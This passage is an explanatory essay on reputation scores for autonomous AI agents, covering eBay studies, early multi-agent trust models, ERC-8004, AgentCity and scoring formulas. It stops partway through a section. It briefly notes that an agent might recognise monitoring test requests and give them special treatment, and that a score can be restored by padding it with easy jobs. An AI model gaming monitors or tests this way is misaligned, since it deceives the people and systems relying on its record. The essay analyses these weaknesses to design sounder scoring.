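# Reputation Scores for Autonomous Agents in Open Networks

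## What a reputation score is and why open agent networks use one

A reputation score summarizes a software agent's past conduct as a single number, which other parties check before they give the agent access to a service, hire it or pay it. The idea comes from online marketplaces, where buyers rate sellers they will never meet. It matters more now that agents running on large language models find one another, delegate subtasks and make payments across company boundaries.

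Suppose a small importer leaves its purchasing to such an agent. The agent has until morning and a budget of $60 to get a forty-page supply contract translated from Vietnamese. A public directory lists three translation agents that would take the job. One has an average rating of 4.9 out of 5 from twelve clients, another has 4.6 from nine hundred, and the third registered last week and has no ratings. No company has vetted any of them. If the chosen agent keeps the fee and returns nonsense, the importer has nowhere to complain. Since nobody at the importer reads Vietnamese, a subtly wrong penalty clause might go unnoticed for months.

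### The terms

An *agent* is a software system that acts and transacts with little step-by-step human direction. Agents today usually run on large language models, but the idea is older. Sabater (2003), in *Trust and reputation for agent societies*, described agents as computer systems capable of flexible autonomous action in an unpredictable and open environment. Each agent has a *principal*, the person or organisation that controls it and could have to answer for it. The importer is the principal of the purchasing agent. The principals of the three translators are unknown, and one person could control all three. The directory is part of an *open system*, a network that agents join and leave without a central operator's permission. The purchasing agent is the *relying party*, whoever consults a score to decide how to treat an agent.

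Two kinds of material go into a score. A *behavioural record* is a stored observation of what an agent did, such as a task outcome, a payment, a monitored action or a client's rating. An *enforcement event* is a recorded finding that an agent broke a rule, with any sanction that followed, such as a warning, a freeze or a forfeited deposit. A score's *maturity* is the amount of evidence behind it, which is separate from how high the score is. A 4.6 from nine hundred clients is far more mature than a 4.9 from twelve, but a relying party that sorts by score alone will pick the 4.9.

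Much of the disagreement about reputation scores is about how they are used more than how they are calculated. In *advisory use*, the score affects how much checking, exposure or priority an agent gets but cannot settle a consequential decision alone. *Exposure* is the most a relying party can lose to an agent in one dealing, which for the importer is much more than $60. In *sole reliance*, the score alone settles the decision, either because a rule requires it or because the people in charge no longer look at anything else. The purchasing agent is making advisory use of the score if it picks the 4.6 translator, sends it two trial pages and has another agent translate them back, but it is relying solely on the score if it just picks the translator with the highest number and pays.

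*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, makes a related distinction between reputation, which is an agent's public and verifiable history, and trust, which is a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task at hand. An agent can have an excellent reputation and still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job. The framework uses reputation both as advice and as an automatic trigger. In the advisory use, agents with little trust work under transaction caps and mandatory oversight. In the automatic use, a sudden drop in an agent's score is enough on its own to cancel its access tokens immediately.

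### Prediction and incentive

The purchasing agent faces two risks. A translator may be bad at Vietnamese contracts, a problem economists call hidden quality. Or it may be good at them but cut corners once hired, for example by using a cheaper model, which is called hidden effort. A score can help with both problems, but in different ways.

When quality is hidden, a reputation score serves as a forecast, and it is useful only to the extent that past conduct predicts future conduct. Some evidence that it does comes from the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, report figures from one day's transactions in 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record, 0.71% of sales (21 of 2,948) ended in neutral or negative feedback. Among similar sellers with exactly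 one earlier blemish, the rate was 2.50% (7 of 280), about three and a half times as high, though the counts are small. For sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, one blemish was associated with no detectable difference. Without any information about past conduct, buyers will pay only what an average seller's goods are worth, so the better sellers leave and the average falls further.

When others can't observe an agent's effort, a reputation score gives the agent something to lose by cheating. Resnick and colleagues take the condition for this to work from the economist Carl Shapiro: the agent must lose more from a damaged reputation than it gains by cheating. In a simplified version that ignores discounting, let *g* be the one-off gain from cheating, *p* the extra that a good reputation earns on each deal, and *n* the number of later deals on which a cheating agent would lose that extra.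 Honesty pays when *n* × *p* > *g*. For *p* to be above zero, relying parties have to reward a good score, and *n* is large only if the agent expects to stay in business under the same identity.

The principal, rather than the agent, responds to this incentive. The person who collects a translation program's fees, for example, may well worry about next year's income. This also means that how well a score predicts behavior can differ from how strong an incentive it provides. A principal who replaces the underlying model still has every reason to protect the identity's reputation, but the old records describe a system that no longer runs. If a principal plans to abandon the identity, they no longer have a reason to protect its reputation, even if the score has described the agent accurately so far.

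### With an operator and without one

On a platform with an operator, a reputation score rarely has to screen for quality or punish bad effort alone, because the operator can vet agents before they join and close the accounts of those that make too little effort. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) describes an open system as one where agents come and go freely and belong to owners with different aims, so they are likely to be unreliable and self-interested. No agent knows everything about its surroundings, and no central authority can control them all. According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), participants in an open agent network cannot count on a common identity provider, audit mechanism, reputation system, incentive rule or way of settling payments.

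If nobody can expel a member, the main penalty left is for others to decide individually not to deal with it. They can do that only if they know how it has behaved, and a shared score is an easy way to find out.

| What the relying party needs | On an operator-run platform | In an open system |
|---|---|---|
| To know who it is dealing with | The operator verifies the principal before admission | Credentials: signed statements from third parties about an agent's owner or skills |
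| To see misconduct punished | The operator suspends or expels the account | Deposits: the agent puts up money and forfeits it after proven misconduct |
| To know that the work is sound | The operator hears complaints and rules on them | Independent validation: a third party audits or repeats the work |
| To avoid paying for nothing | The operator refunds the buyer | Escrow: a third party or a piece of contract code holds the payment until the work passes |
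| To know about past conduct | The operator retains each account's full history | Reputation: anyone computes a score from whatever records are available |

Every entry in the right-hand column depends on somebody else. A credential is only as trustworthy as its issuer. The deposit arrangement, usually called staking and slashing, needs a party or mechanism that can establish misconduct before the deposit is forfeited. Escrow leaves open who decides whether the work is acceptable, and it adds friction. eBay buyers normally paid before receiving the goods, yet Resnick and colleagues note that people used escrow services infrequently.

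Feedback on an agent costs almost nothing to tally and send to millions of people. Reputation also works for tasks that validation cannot cover. Tomašev and colleagues note that a delegator can hand a mathematical proof to a stranger because the result is easy to check, whereas open-ended research requires either a delegatee one already trusts or expensive oversight. But client ratings are weakest for these same tasks. For example, an importer who cannot read Vietnamese will rate a translation on whether it arrived on time and sounds fluent.

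How much screening an open system needs depends on who joins it. *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) cites researchers' estimates that 12% to 20% of the add-on "skills" in repositories for OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant agent, and similar tools were deliberately harmful. Riley doubts that filters will catch them all and proposes that public institutions keep lists of software that has passed a check. He has an interest in this proposal because he heads the Data Transfer Initiative, which has built a similar registry for data portability. Such a list also gives whoever maintains it some of the power of a central operator, because they can leave an agent off.

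### From auction feedback to agent registries

eBay's system was the best known of the early ones, and it was very simple. After an auction, buyer and seller could each give the other +1, 0 or −1 and a line of text. A user's score was the number of distinct users who had given a positive rating minus the number who had given a negative one, and it appeared on every page where a seller listed an item. Apart from pursuing fraud, eBay imposed no penalties of its own. Buyers did most of the disciplining, if anyone did.

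To measure the value of a reputation score, Resnick and colleagues ran what they describe as the first randomised controlled field experiment on an internet reputation mechanism. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay under an identity with a score above 2,000 and a single negative. He created seven new seller identities with no history and assembled 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. He randomly assigned one lot in each pair to the established identity and the other to a new one. Starting price, shipping terms and service were the same for both, but the two lots in a pair ran in different weeks. Two pairs were lost to a pricing mistake. Of the remaining lots, the established identity sold 63% and the new ones 56%, and the estimated difference in buyers' willingness to pay was 8.1%.

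That figure is often cited, but it is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about −1% to about +19%, and the result is significant only on a one-sided test. Past customers' private experience with Swanson, rather than his public score, could also explain part or all of the premium. People who had left him feedback before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidder-and-lot combinations on his established listings and 11% on the new ones.

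In a follow-up, the researchers bought from three of the new identities, left one or two negative ratings for each, and then ran 35 more pairs. Sellers with negatives sold 14 lots and sellers without sold 16, with no measurable difference in price. The sample is small, but the result is surprising because the 1999 figures suggest that buyers should heed an early negative. The researchers' main conjecture is that most buyers never clicked through to the details and looked only at the net score, which barely differed between the paired sellers. If so, the way a site summarizes a seller's record determines which parts of it affect buyers.

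The premium also gives a rough idea of the incentive to be honest. At the median price of $14.99, it is $1.23 a lot. A seller who kept the payment and sent nothing would gain at most about $15, so it would take thirteen later sales without the premium for the seller to lose money by cheating. This assumes that one cheat destroys the whole premium, but Resnick and colleagues had no data on how many times a seller could cheat before that happened.

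The experiment also showed, without doing harm, how little can be inferred from an identity. *Sybil identities* are multiple identities that pass for independent parties but are run by one principal. In the experiment, one dealer ran eight seller accounts, invented buyers left the bad ratings, and no bidder is known to have noticed. *Whitewashing* is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. On eBay, this required only registering again and starting from a score of zero.

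File-sharing networks such as Gnutella, which appeared around 2000, had no central company that could ban a peer for serving a corrupted file under a popular title, so researchers proposed that peers rate one another after each download and pool the ratings. In the same years, researchers working on multi-agent systems were questioning whether each participant should have a single public score. Sabater and Sierra, in *REGRET*, objected that eBay and Amazon Auctions gave each user a single global reputation, the same for every observer. In their model, usually written ReGreT, each agent forms its own view of another from its own experience, reports from members of its group, and the behaviour of the other agent's group. The model also combines narrow judgements into broad ones. In their example, being a good seller is 60% product quality, 20% price and 20% delivery. It also gives a reliability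 figure alongside the reputation, an early form of maturity.

A test of the ReGreT reputation model simulated a trader who behaved well for 66 dealings and then defrauded people in the next 134. The trader's score fell slowly when it was an average of all past ratings, as on Amazon Auctions. It fell quickly under ReGreT, which was set to count only the last 20 ratings, and under Sporas, an earlier academic model that discounts old ratings in a similar way.

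FIRE followed in 2004 and was designed for open systems. Huynh and colleagues combined four sources: an agent's direct experience, rules about roles and relationships (a shared owner, for example), reports from witnesses, and references that the rated agent collects from past clients and presents itself. An agent will show only its best references, so they probably flatter it, but they are available even to a newcomer who knows no witnesses. In a simulation with 100 service providers of varying quality, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more utility than agents using Sporas, and agents choosing at random did worst. Part of FIRE's lead over Sporas comes from the set-up. Service deteriorated with distance, which made other agents' ratings noisy and favoured a model that gave more weight to first-hand experience. The simulation also assumed that every agent reported honestly, which is a more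 serious limitation for an open system.

The agents in these studies were mostly simulated, but by 2025 and 2026 real ones could reach each other. Zhu and colleagues list several protocols that connect agents from different makers to tools and to one another, including the Model Context Protocol and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, and observe that the agents still lack shared foundations for trust. Proposed foundations include ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that sets up registries for identity, reputation and validation, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries of skills and past performance will scale. They prefer decentralised market hubs, where agents bid for advertised tasks and back their bids with digital certificates. They would also let reputation take the form of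 a portfolio of signed credentials for particular skills, which is closer to ReGreT than to eBay. A tamper-evident ledger preserves false ratings as well as honest ones, and Zhu and colleagues, who favour blockchains for this work, concede that a blockchain cannot determine whether an agent's reasoning was correct or its information true.

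## Choosing the records a score is built from

A score can be no better than the records behind it, and those records differ widely in who writes them and what they prove. An agent looking for a translator might find client ratings, proof of payment or completed tasks, monitoring data, independent checks of past work, and findings of misconduct.

### Five kinds of evidence

A client rating comes from someone who paid for the work or claims to have. By itself, it proves only that a particular account submitted a number. The client may be unable to judge the work, like the importer who reads no Vietnamese, or may be rating something else entirely. The public records of ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries, contain examples. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for agent 14645, from January, gives a score of 80 with the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is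 going to change the industry," but names no task. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for agent 55140, from June, gives 83 for "accuracy", but the reviewer had only looked at the agent's published description and checked that the agent responded.

Ratings are attractive because they cost little to collect. An honest rating goes through the same kind of transaction as a fake one, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

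A payment proof is harder to invent than a rating alone. x402, a protocol for paying inside an ordinary web request, records the payment as a blockchain transaction, and the client can attach the transaction's identifier to a rating. Collecting the proof takes almost no extra work because the deal itself produces it. The proof shows that money moved from one address to another, but not that the work was any good or that the two addresses have different owners, since a principal can pay itself.

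The agent supplies task proofs by signing a log of its prompts, outputs and tool calls. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects these logs in batches of 128 and publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of each batch on a blockchain, which makes any later change to a log detectable. On their test system, the median batch reached the blockchain within 174 milliseconds of filling up. Storing and examining the logs probably takes more resources than publishing the fingerprints. A signature shows whom to hold responsible for a false record but, as Hu and colleagues concede, cannot guarantee that a record is true.

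A monitoring service can also test an agent at intervals, without asking any client's opinion. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples such as uptime of 99.77%, a success rate of 89% and a response time of 560 milliseconds. These figures are precise but narrow, since a translation agent could answer every request in half a second and still translate badly. An agent that recognises the test requests can also give them special treatment, and a success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the jobs were. Someone also has to pay for the monitoring for as long as the agent operates.

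An independent validator might repeat a job or check a proof that a specified program ran, but such a proof doesn't show whether the program translates well. Repeating the job can give strong evidence of quality, but it may cost as much as the original. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) reserve repetition for high-value tasks and warn that if all the agents repeating a task run on the same language model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the work is right.

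"Validated" can also mean much less than this. A draft Ethereum proposal for verifying registered agents covers whether an agent's website responds, whether its security certificate is valid and whether its wallet appears in threat databases. A translation agent could pass all of these checks without having done any translation.

An enforcement event records that a body with the authority to decide found that an agent broke a rule. The finding may still be wrong if the evidence was poor or the body was biased. These events take a lot of work to produce because someone has to investigate. A single entry can badly damage an agent's business, so its details matter more than a rating's do.

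### What an enforcement event should contain

Suppose a client complains that a translation agent sent a confidential contract to an outside service, and a panel upholds the complaint. A usable entry would need at least these fields:

| Field | Example | Why the scorer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No sharing of client files with third parties | To tell a breach of confidence from a late delivery |
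| Evidence | Fingerprint of the network log, and where to request the log | To let others check the finding |
| Severity | Serious: one contract exposed | To avoid treating a formatting error like fraud |
| Who decided | The panel's signature and the rules it follows | To judge how far to trust the finding |
| Sanction | Thirty-day freeze | To know what penalty the agent has already had |
| Appeal status | Open for another two weeks | To know whether the finding is final |
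| Expiry | Two years without another breach | To stop an old lapse from counting forever |

Hu and colleagues describe an entry with a path to the evidence, a violation code, a penalty and a signature. These fields cover the rule, the evidence, the sanction and, in part, who decided. Hu and colleagues specify no fields for appeals or expiry, and a reader would have to infer severity from the violation code.

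The entry should also be created only after a finding. Anyone can make an accusation, so if accusations lowered a score, a competitor could hurt a rival just by filing a complaint. Automated alarms raise the same problem. Hu and colleagues use a model to predict whether an agent is about to misbehave. When the predicted risk passes a threshold, 0.7 in their experiments, their system can restrict the agent's participation in upcoming tasks and open arbitration, so the restriction may come before anyone has decided whether the agent did anything wrong. The system can also publish a changed reputation in response to either an alert or arbitration.

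Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are malicious, and an alarm catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 18 malicious agents and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged agents are honest. A temporary freeze may still make sense if an agent seems to be leaking files, but its score should not change until the case is decided. In AgentCity, for example, an anomaly can automatically freeze an agent's work, and a human panel can then lift the freeze. In the developers' forum thread *ERC-8004*, one validation provider describes a window of at least 24 hours in which others can challenge a result before it becomes final.

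If the translator wins its appeal, the panel has to add an entry that reverses the original, because nobody can delete an entry from a blockchain. The scorer then has to recompute the score as if the finding had never existed. A compensating bonus would not have the same effect. For example, if a score moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, an agent at 0.90 falls to 0.81 after a finding that counts as zero. Five more jobs rated 0.90 bring it back to about 0.85, and a perfect result added as compensation brings it to 0.86, whereas recomputing without the finding gives 0.90. A system that keeps only the latest score cannot do this recomputation. Even a full correction will not restore the jobs the agent lost in the meantime, and any service that copied the old score has to be notified of the reversal.

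A count of findings is also hard to interpret without knowing how many times the agent could have broken the rule. Three breaches in 9,000 jobs is a rate of 0.03%, and one breach in 20 is 5%, yet a ranking by number of breaches puts the second agent ahead. For a confidentiality rule, the right denominator is the number of jobs that involved confidential files, and if inspectors checked only some of those jobs, only the inspected ones count. An agent with no breaches in 20 inspected jobs could still have a true breach rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% for an agent with none in 900. The scorer therefore needs activity records even for agents that have never received a complaint.

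### ERC-8004: almost anyone can write a record

Of the three designs discussed here, only ERC-8004 is in public use. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August, and the design went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By mid-May, Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

A principal first registers the agent in the identity registry, which issues a token with an agent number. The token is the same kind used for digital collectibles, so its owner can sell it. The token also points to a registration file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it.

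After a job, the client can write to the reputation registry. A feedback record contains:

- the agent's number and the client's address, which the registry takes from the sender of the transaction, so that, as Quicknode (2026) explains, a rating can appear under a wallet's name only if that wallet submitted it;
- a value and its number of decimal places, so that −32 with one decimal place can stand for a loss of 3.2%, an example in the reference implementation *trustless agents erc ri*;
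- up to two tags that name what the value measures, such as uptime;
- optionally, the service address the client used, a link to a longer file and the file's fingerprint.

The longer file can include the task and a proof of payment, but neither is required, and Xiong and colleagues find that few records are based on a verifiable interaction. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis of the rating network, reports that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely rate one another.

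The registry rejects ratings from an agent's owner or authorised operators, but it compares only addresses, so an owner can get around the ban with a second wallet. Under an earlier version of the Ethereum text, an agent would also sign an authorisation for each client when it accepted a task. This limited ratings to clients the agent had agreed to serve, but the agent could refuse to sign for a client it expected to complain. According to that version, authorisation only partly mitigated spam. The current version omits this step.

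Only the client that gave a rating can revoke it. The registry flags a revoked rating but does not delete it, so the history remains open to inspection. Anyone can append a response to a rating. For example, the agent might show that it gave a refund, or an outside service might label the rating as spam. An agent can therefore reply to a false rating, but the standard provides no way to appeal it. The standard also has no separate record type for enforcement events. A panel could post its finding as a negative value, but a reader who didn't recognise the panel's address couldn't distinguish it from an unhappy client's rating.

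In the validation registry, the agent's owner or operator asks a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator posts its result. Since the agent's side chooses both the job and the validator, the results may flatter the agent, as the references in FIRE can. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

The standard does not handle payments or set penalties for dishonest validators, and it cannot establish that an agent has the skills it advertises. It also leaves others to decide whose ratings should count. According to Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.3.4*, the documentation for a programming library, anyone who requests a summary must list the client addresses to include, as a defence against floods of fake ratings. Different services can therefore produce different scores from the same records. Quicknode's explorer, for example,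 leaves out revoked ratings, values outside 0 to 100 and ratings whose main tag is not on its list.

### AgentCity: the governance layer writes the record

AgentCity bases its score on results from its own verification process rather than on client ratings. The reputation ledger is kept in a contract that agents cannot alter.

Before a job starts, the system confirms the agent's identity and owner and compares its code with a registered fingerprint. After doing the work, the agent must publish a fingerprint of its activity log before anyone evaluates the result, which prevents it from rewriting the log later. Two separate scorers compare the agent's behaviour with its own past behaviour, and a large deviation triggers a freeze. The system then verifies the output by matching fingerprints where only one output can be correct, repeating the work for high-value tasks, or referring contested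 cases to people. If the output passes a final rule check, the system calculates a new reputation score. Agents start with a score of 0.5. They can vote on how to organise their work, but only humans can change how quickly old results lose influence.

A human panel of at least five hears serious cases. It can freeze or unfreeze an agent and order sanctions against the agent's registered owner. Members with ties to a participating agent cannot sit. Each member puts up a deposit, and a two-thirds majority can take part of it as a penalty.

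This makes fake client ratings useless, but it relies heavily on trust in the verifiers and the panel. Ruan (2026) argues in a companion working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, that an agent's standing is only as trustworthy as the institution that enforces it. This also applies to AgentCity, whose design assumes that the system's own clerk agents, including the one that registers identities and owners, are trustworthy, and that enough panel members act competently and in good faith. An open network that adopted AgentCity's design would be accepting something close to an operator.

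There is no evidence yet that AgentCity works at scale. Ruan and Zhang report small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. Their main experiments, which also simulate the human panel, are still in progress. Both authors are at the NetX Foundation, and Ruan's working paper promotes the NetX blockchain as the infrastructure for this kind of governance.

### Deliberative Curation: sanctions for agents that forget

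*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for a knowledge base that agents write and review together. Each agent has a permanent history of its contributions, votes and sanctions. An agent that repeatedly commits violations first gets a warning, then a limit on how often it can act, then suspended privileges, and eventually a ban. Serious violations, such as coordinated manipulation, count more than poor content.

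The protocol treats malfunction separately from misconduct. Random errors, such as a reviewer's erratic votes, are probably caused by a bug, but errors that vary systematically with the quality of the material, such as consistently rejecting good contributions, may be deliberate. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions go into a low-priority queue. It moves up the ladder only if its operator fails to repair it in time. This distinction seems fair for assigning punishment, but it matters less to a client who wants a forecast, because a translator that garbles clauses by accident is no more useful than one that does so on purpose.

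Johnson's case for containment begins with the fact that many agents are stateless, meaning they retain no memory between interactions. An agent warned yesterday may not remember the warning today, so the warning cannot change its behaviour. A rate limit or suspension limits the damage the agent can do even then, because the system enforces it whether or not the agent remembers the reason. Deterrence still has a role where an attentive operator can fix or pause the agent, so the protocol notifies operators of more serious sanctions and lets anyone responsible for an agent look up its status.

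Even containment depends on identities being hard to replace. Johnson identifies each agent by an API key, a string of characters that a program presents to gain access. If a principal can easily get another key, a ban blocks little more than the old one. Johnson simulated the voting parts of the protocol with 100 agents, but the simulation never triggered the sanctions, so it provides no evidence about how well they work.

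### What happens when the agent changes

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity connect its operator, service address, model or software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, so the scorer has to decide which of them each record belongs to.

| Record belongs to | If the model changes | If the agent changes hands | If the principal registers again |
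|---|---|---|---|
| A key | The record stays | Whoever gets the key gets the record | The new key has no record |
| A saleable token | The record stays | The buyer gets the record | The new token has no record |
| A model version | The new version has no record | The record stays with the version | The record returns if the version is the same |
| A principal | The record stays | The seller retains the record | The record follows the principal |

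A key is simple to check but easy to steal. Ethernal's *erc 8004 trustless agent identity* describes a partial remedy in which the owner keeps the identity token in an offline wallet and gives the agent a separate key for daily work. Someone who steals the working key does not gain ownership of the identity.

A token makes it convenient to sell a business legitimately, and satisfied clients make that business worth more, but the buyer also acquires ratings that somebody else earned. ERC-8004 clears the payment wallet when a token changes hands, which prevents the buyer's fees from going to the seller, but the ratings stay with the token. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, an alternative design, uses a token that its owner cannot transfer. That rules out an ordinary token sale, though a principal could presumably still hand over the private key or sell the company that controls it. Where transfers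 are public, as in ERC-8004, a scorer can show how many ratings were given before the most recent transfer.

Attaching the record to a principal solves more of these problems. AgentCity links every agent to a human owner, and its panel can freeze all of that owner's agents at once. But this approach requires somebody to verify who the owner is, and an open system cannot assume that anyone will.

The most awkward case is a change of model, because it can happen without any visible sign. Suppose the translator with a 4.6 average from 900 clients switches to a cheaper model, and clients now rate its work 3.6 on average. After 100 more jobs, the overall average has fallen only to 4.5. After another 800, it is 4.1, still well above what a new client should expect. A separate average for the new model would have been 3.6 from the start, although based on few ratings at first.

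ERC-8004 does not require the principal to disclose the switch to a different model. Its registration file has version fields for communication protocols but none for the model. Even a fingerprint of the agent's code may miss the switch if the agent calls a model hosted by another company, because the model can change without any change to the code. AgentCity's comparison with past behaviour might detect the switch, but it could just as easily freeze an agent after an improvement.

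It is better to divide an agent's record by what each part describes than to erase all of it after every change. Erasing everything would give principals a reason to conceal or avoid upgrades, and one with a serious violation could change models to get rid of it. Accuracy ratings would belong to the model version, and a new version would start with little evidence of its own, perhaps with its predecessor's score as a provisional guide. Late refunds and deliberate breaches of confidence would stay with the principal. If a faulty model caused a breach and the principal replaced it, the finding should remain with a note of the repair, so that a relying party can decide whether the repair is convincing. This only works if the principal reports the change or someone else detects it. Until then, the importer's best protection may be to test the agent from time to time with a page or two of contract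 for which the importer already has a good translation, mixed in with the ordinary work.

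## Turning one agent's record into a number

The obvious score is the share of an agent's jobs that went well, but it is misleading when the record is short. A translator with three successes in three jobs scores 100%, while one with 194 successes in 200 jobs scores only 97%. But a translator who does good work only half the time would still succeed at three out of three jobs one time in eight, so a useful formula has to account for how little evidence a short record provides.

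### Counting successes and failures

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) takes its formula from probability theory. It assumes that each job either succeeds or fails, and that the agent has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of success. It also assumes that, before any jobs, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the plausibility of each value of *p* is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*, which is how probable that record would be if *p* were the true rate. The resulting curve is a beta distribution, and its average is the score.

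To find the average, multiply the curve by *p*, integrate from 0 to 1, and divide by the integral of the curve itself. The integral of *p*^*a* × (1 − *p*)^*b* over that range is *a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)!, so the division is

[(*s* + 1)! *f*! / (*s* + *f* + 2)!] ÷ [*s*! *f*! / (*s* + *f* + 1)!]

and almost everything cancels:

expected success rate = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. An agent with no history scores 0.5, one with three successes out of three scores 4/5 (0.80), and one with 194 out of 200 scores 195/202 (0.965). Jøsang and Ismail also allow partial successes, so a half-satisfied client adds 0.5 to both the success and failure counts.

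The same curve gives a lower bound, the value that the true success rate exceeds with 95% probability. After three successes in three attempts, the probability that *p* lies below *x* is *x*^4, so the bound is the fourth root of 0.05, about 0.47.

| Record | Expected success rate | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 106 of 200 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 194 of 200 | 0.965 | 0.94 |

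Neither the average nor the lower bound is enough alone. A record of three out of three has the same average as seven out of eight, although there is less evidence for it. Three out of three also has the same lower bound as 106 out of 200, although the first agent is promising but barely tested and the second is thoroughly tested but mediocre. A score should therefore be reported with its lower bound or a separate measure of maturity, such as the number of jobs.

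Ranking agents by the lower bound instead of the expected success rate can change who gets hired. In the importer's directory, one translator had 4.9 stars from twelve clients and another had 4.6 from nine hundred. If five stars count as a full success and one star as a full failure, their expected success rates are 0.907 and 0.899, so the first is slightly ahead. Their lower bounds are about 0.76 and 0.88, which puts the second well ahead. The expected rate is a reasonable guide for a two-page trial, but the lower bound is safer for a contract where a mistake could be expensive.

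Both figures assume that the jobs are independent and that the agent's success rate stays constant. If one client supplied all 200 ratings, or the principal changed the model halfway through, a lower bound of 0.94 is far too high.

A cruder way to handle short records is to multiply the success rate by a volume factor, as *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) proposes. The part of its score that covers browser tasks from the last 90 days is the product of the success rate, the number of sessions divided by 100 (capped at 1), and 400. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, the company that issues the sample certificate in the draft.

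Up to 100 sessions, the session count cancels out and an agent gets four points per success. An agent with 50 successes in 50 sessions gets 200 points, and so does an agent with 50 successes in 100. The beta formula gives them 0.98 and 0.50. Stone's formula prevents a single lucky job from producing a high score, but it does so by ignoring failures in the range where there is little evidence.

### How quickly old results should fade

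The beta score gives a job from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. That makes little sense when a principal can replace the model overnight. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use an exponential moving average instead. In their design, agents running on GPT-4 bid for tasks, and a blockchain contract updates an agent's score after each one:

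new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest result

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. After repeated updates, a result from *k* jobs ago has a weight of (1 − λ) × λ^*k*, so each result's weight shrinks with every new job but never reaches zero. The table shows the effect on an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and currently scores 0.95.

| λ | Jobs until a result's weight halves | Score just after one failure | Typical swing from luck alone |
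|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | ±0.13 |
| 0.9 | about 7 | 0.86 | ±0.05 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 0.94 | ±0.015 |

A low λ makes the score respond quickly to a change in the agent, but also makes it react strongly to bad luck. With λ at 0.99, the score is steady but still moves halfway to a new level in 69 jobs. For the translator that switched to a cheaper model after 900 clients, the plain average needed another 900 jobs to move that far. The best λ depends on how often agents in a market change and how many jobs they do.

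A moving average also doesn't show how many jobs a score is based on, so 0.95 looks the same after 20 jobs as after 20,000. The starting value can also take a long time to fade. With λ at 0.99 and an arbitrary starting score of 0.5, the starting score still has 89% of the weight after twelve jobs.

Jøsang and Ismail describe a version of forgetting that avoids part of this problem. Before adding a new result, the scorer multiplies both the success and failure counts by λ. The counts are kept, so a relying party can see how much recent evidence there is. The method also caps the score, because the success count can never exceed 1/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.9, the limit is ten successes, so even a flawless agent cannot score above 11/12, or 0.917. This cap seems right, since ten jobs' worth of evidence doesn't justify more confidence than that.

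All of these rules discount a result according to how many jobs the agent has done since, regardless of how much time has passed. With λ at 0.99, an agent that does 500 jobs a day can reduce a failure to less than 1% of its original weight within a day. An agent that has done nothing for a year keeps its old score, even if its principal has changed everything about it.

Time decay instead discounts each result by its age. Suppose a result loses half its weight every 90 days. After an idle year, 194 successes in 200 jobs count as roughly twelve jobs of evidence. The expected success rate drops from 0.965 to 0.90 and the lower bound from 0.94 to about 0.75. The drawback is that a principal can improve a bad record by waiting. Stone's 90-day window is a blunter form of time decay. A failure counts in full until it leaves the window and then not at all, so a score can jump when the agent has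 done nothing new.

### One violation and a thousand easy jobs

Suppose a panel finds that the translator with 194 successes in 200 jobs leaked a contract, and the scorer counts this enforcement event as 20 failed jobs. The score falls to 195/222, or 0.878. The translator then completes 1,000 easy jobs, such as one-line product labels, without a mistake. Its score rises to 1195/1222, or 0.978, higher than the 0.965 it had before the leak.

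The agent needs only 558 easy jobs to get back to 0.965. The maturity figure doesn't help either, because the extra jobs raise the lower bound from 0.94 to 0.97, which makes the agent look even safer. A moving average recovers faster still. If λ is 0.9 and the finding enters as a single result of zero, thirteen flawless jobs are enough. Yet a thousand product labels are almost no evidence of whether the translator will leak the next contract. An agent could take easy jobs to restore its score, but the score recovers just as quickly if the agent has no such intention.

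The scorer could treat the finding in several ways:

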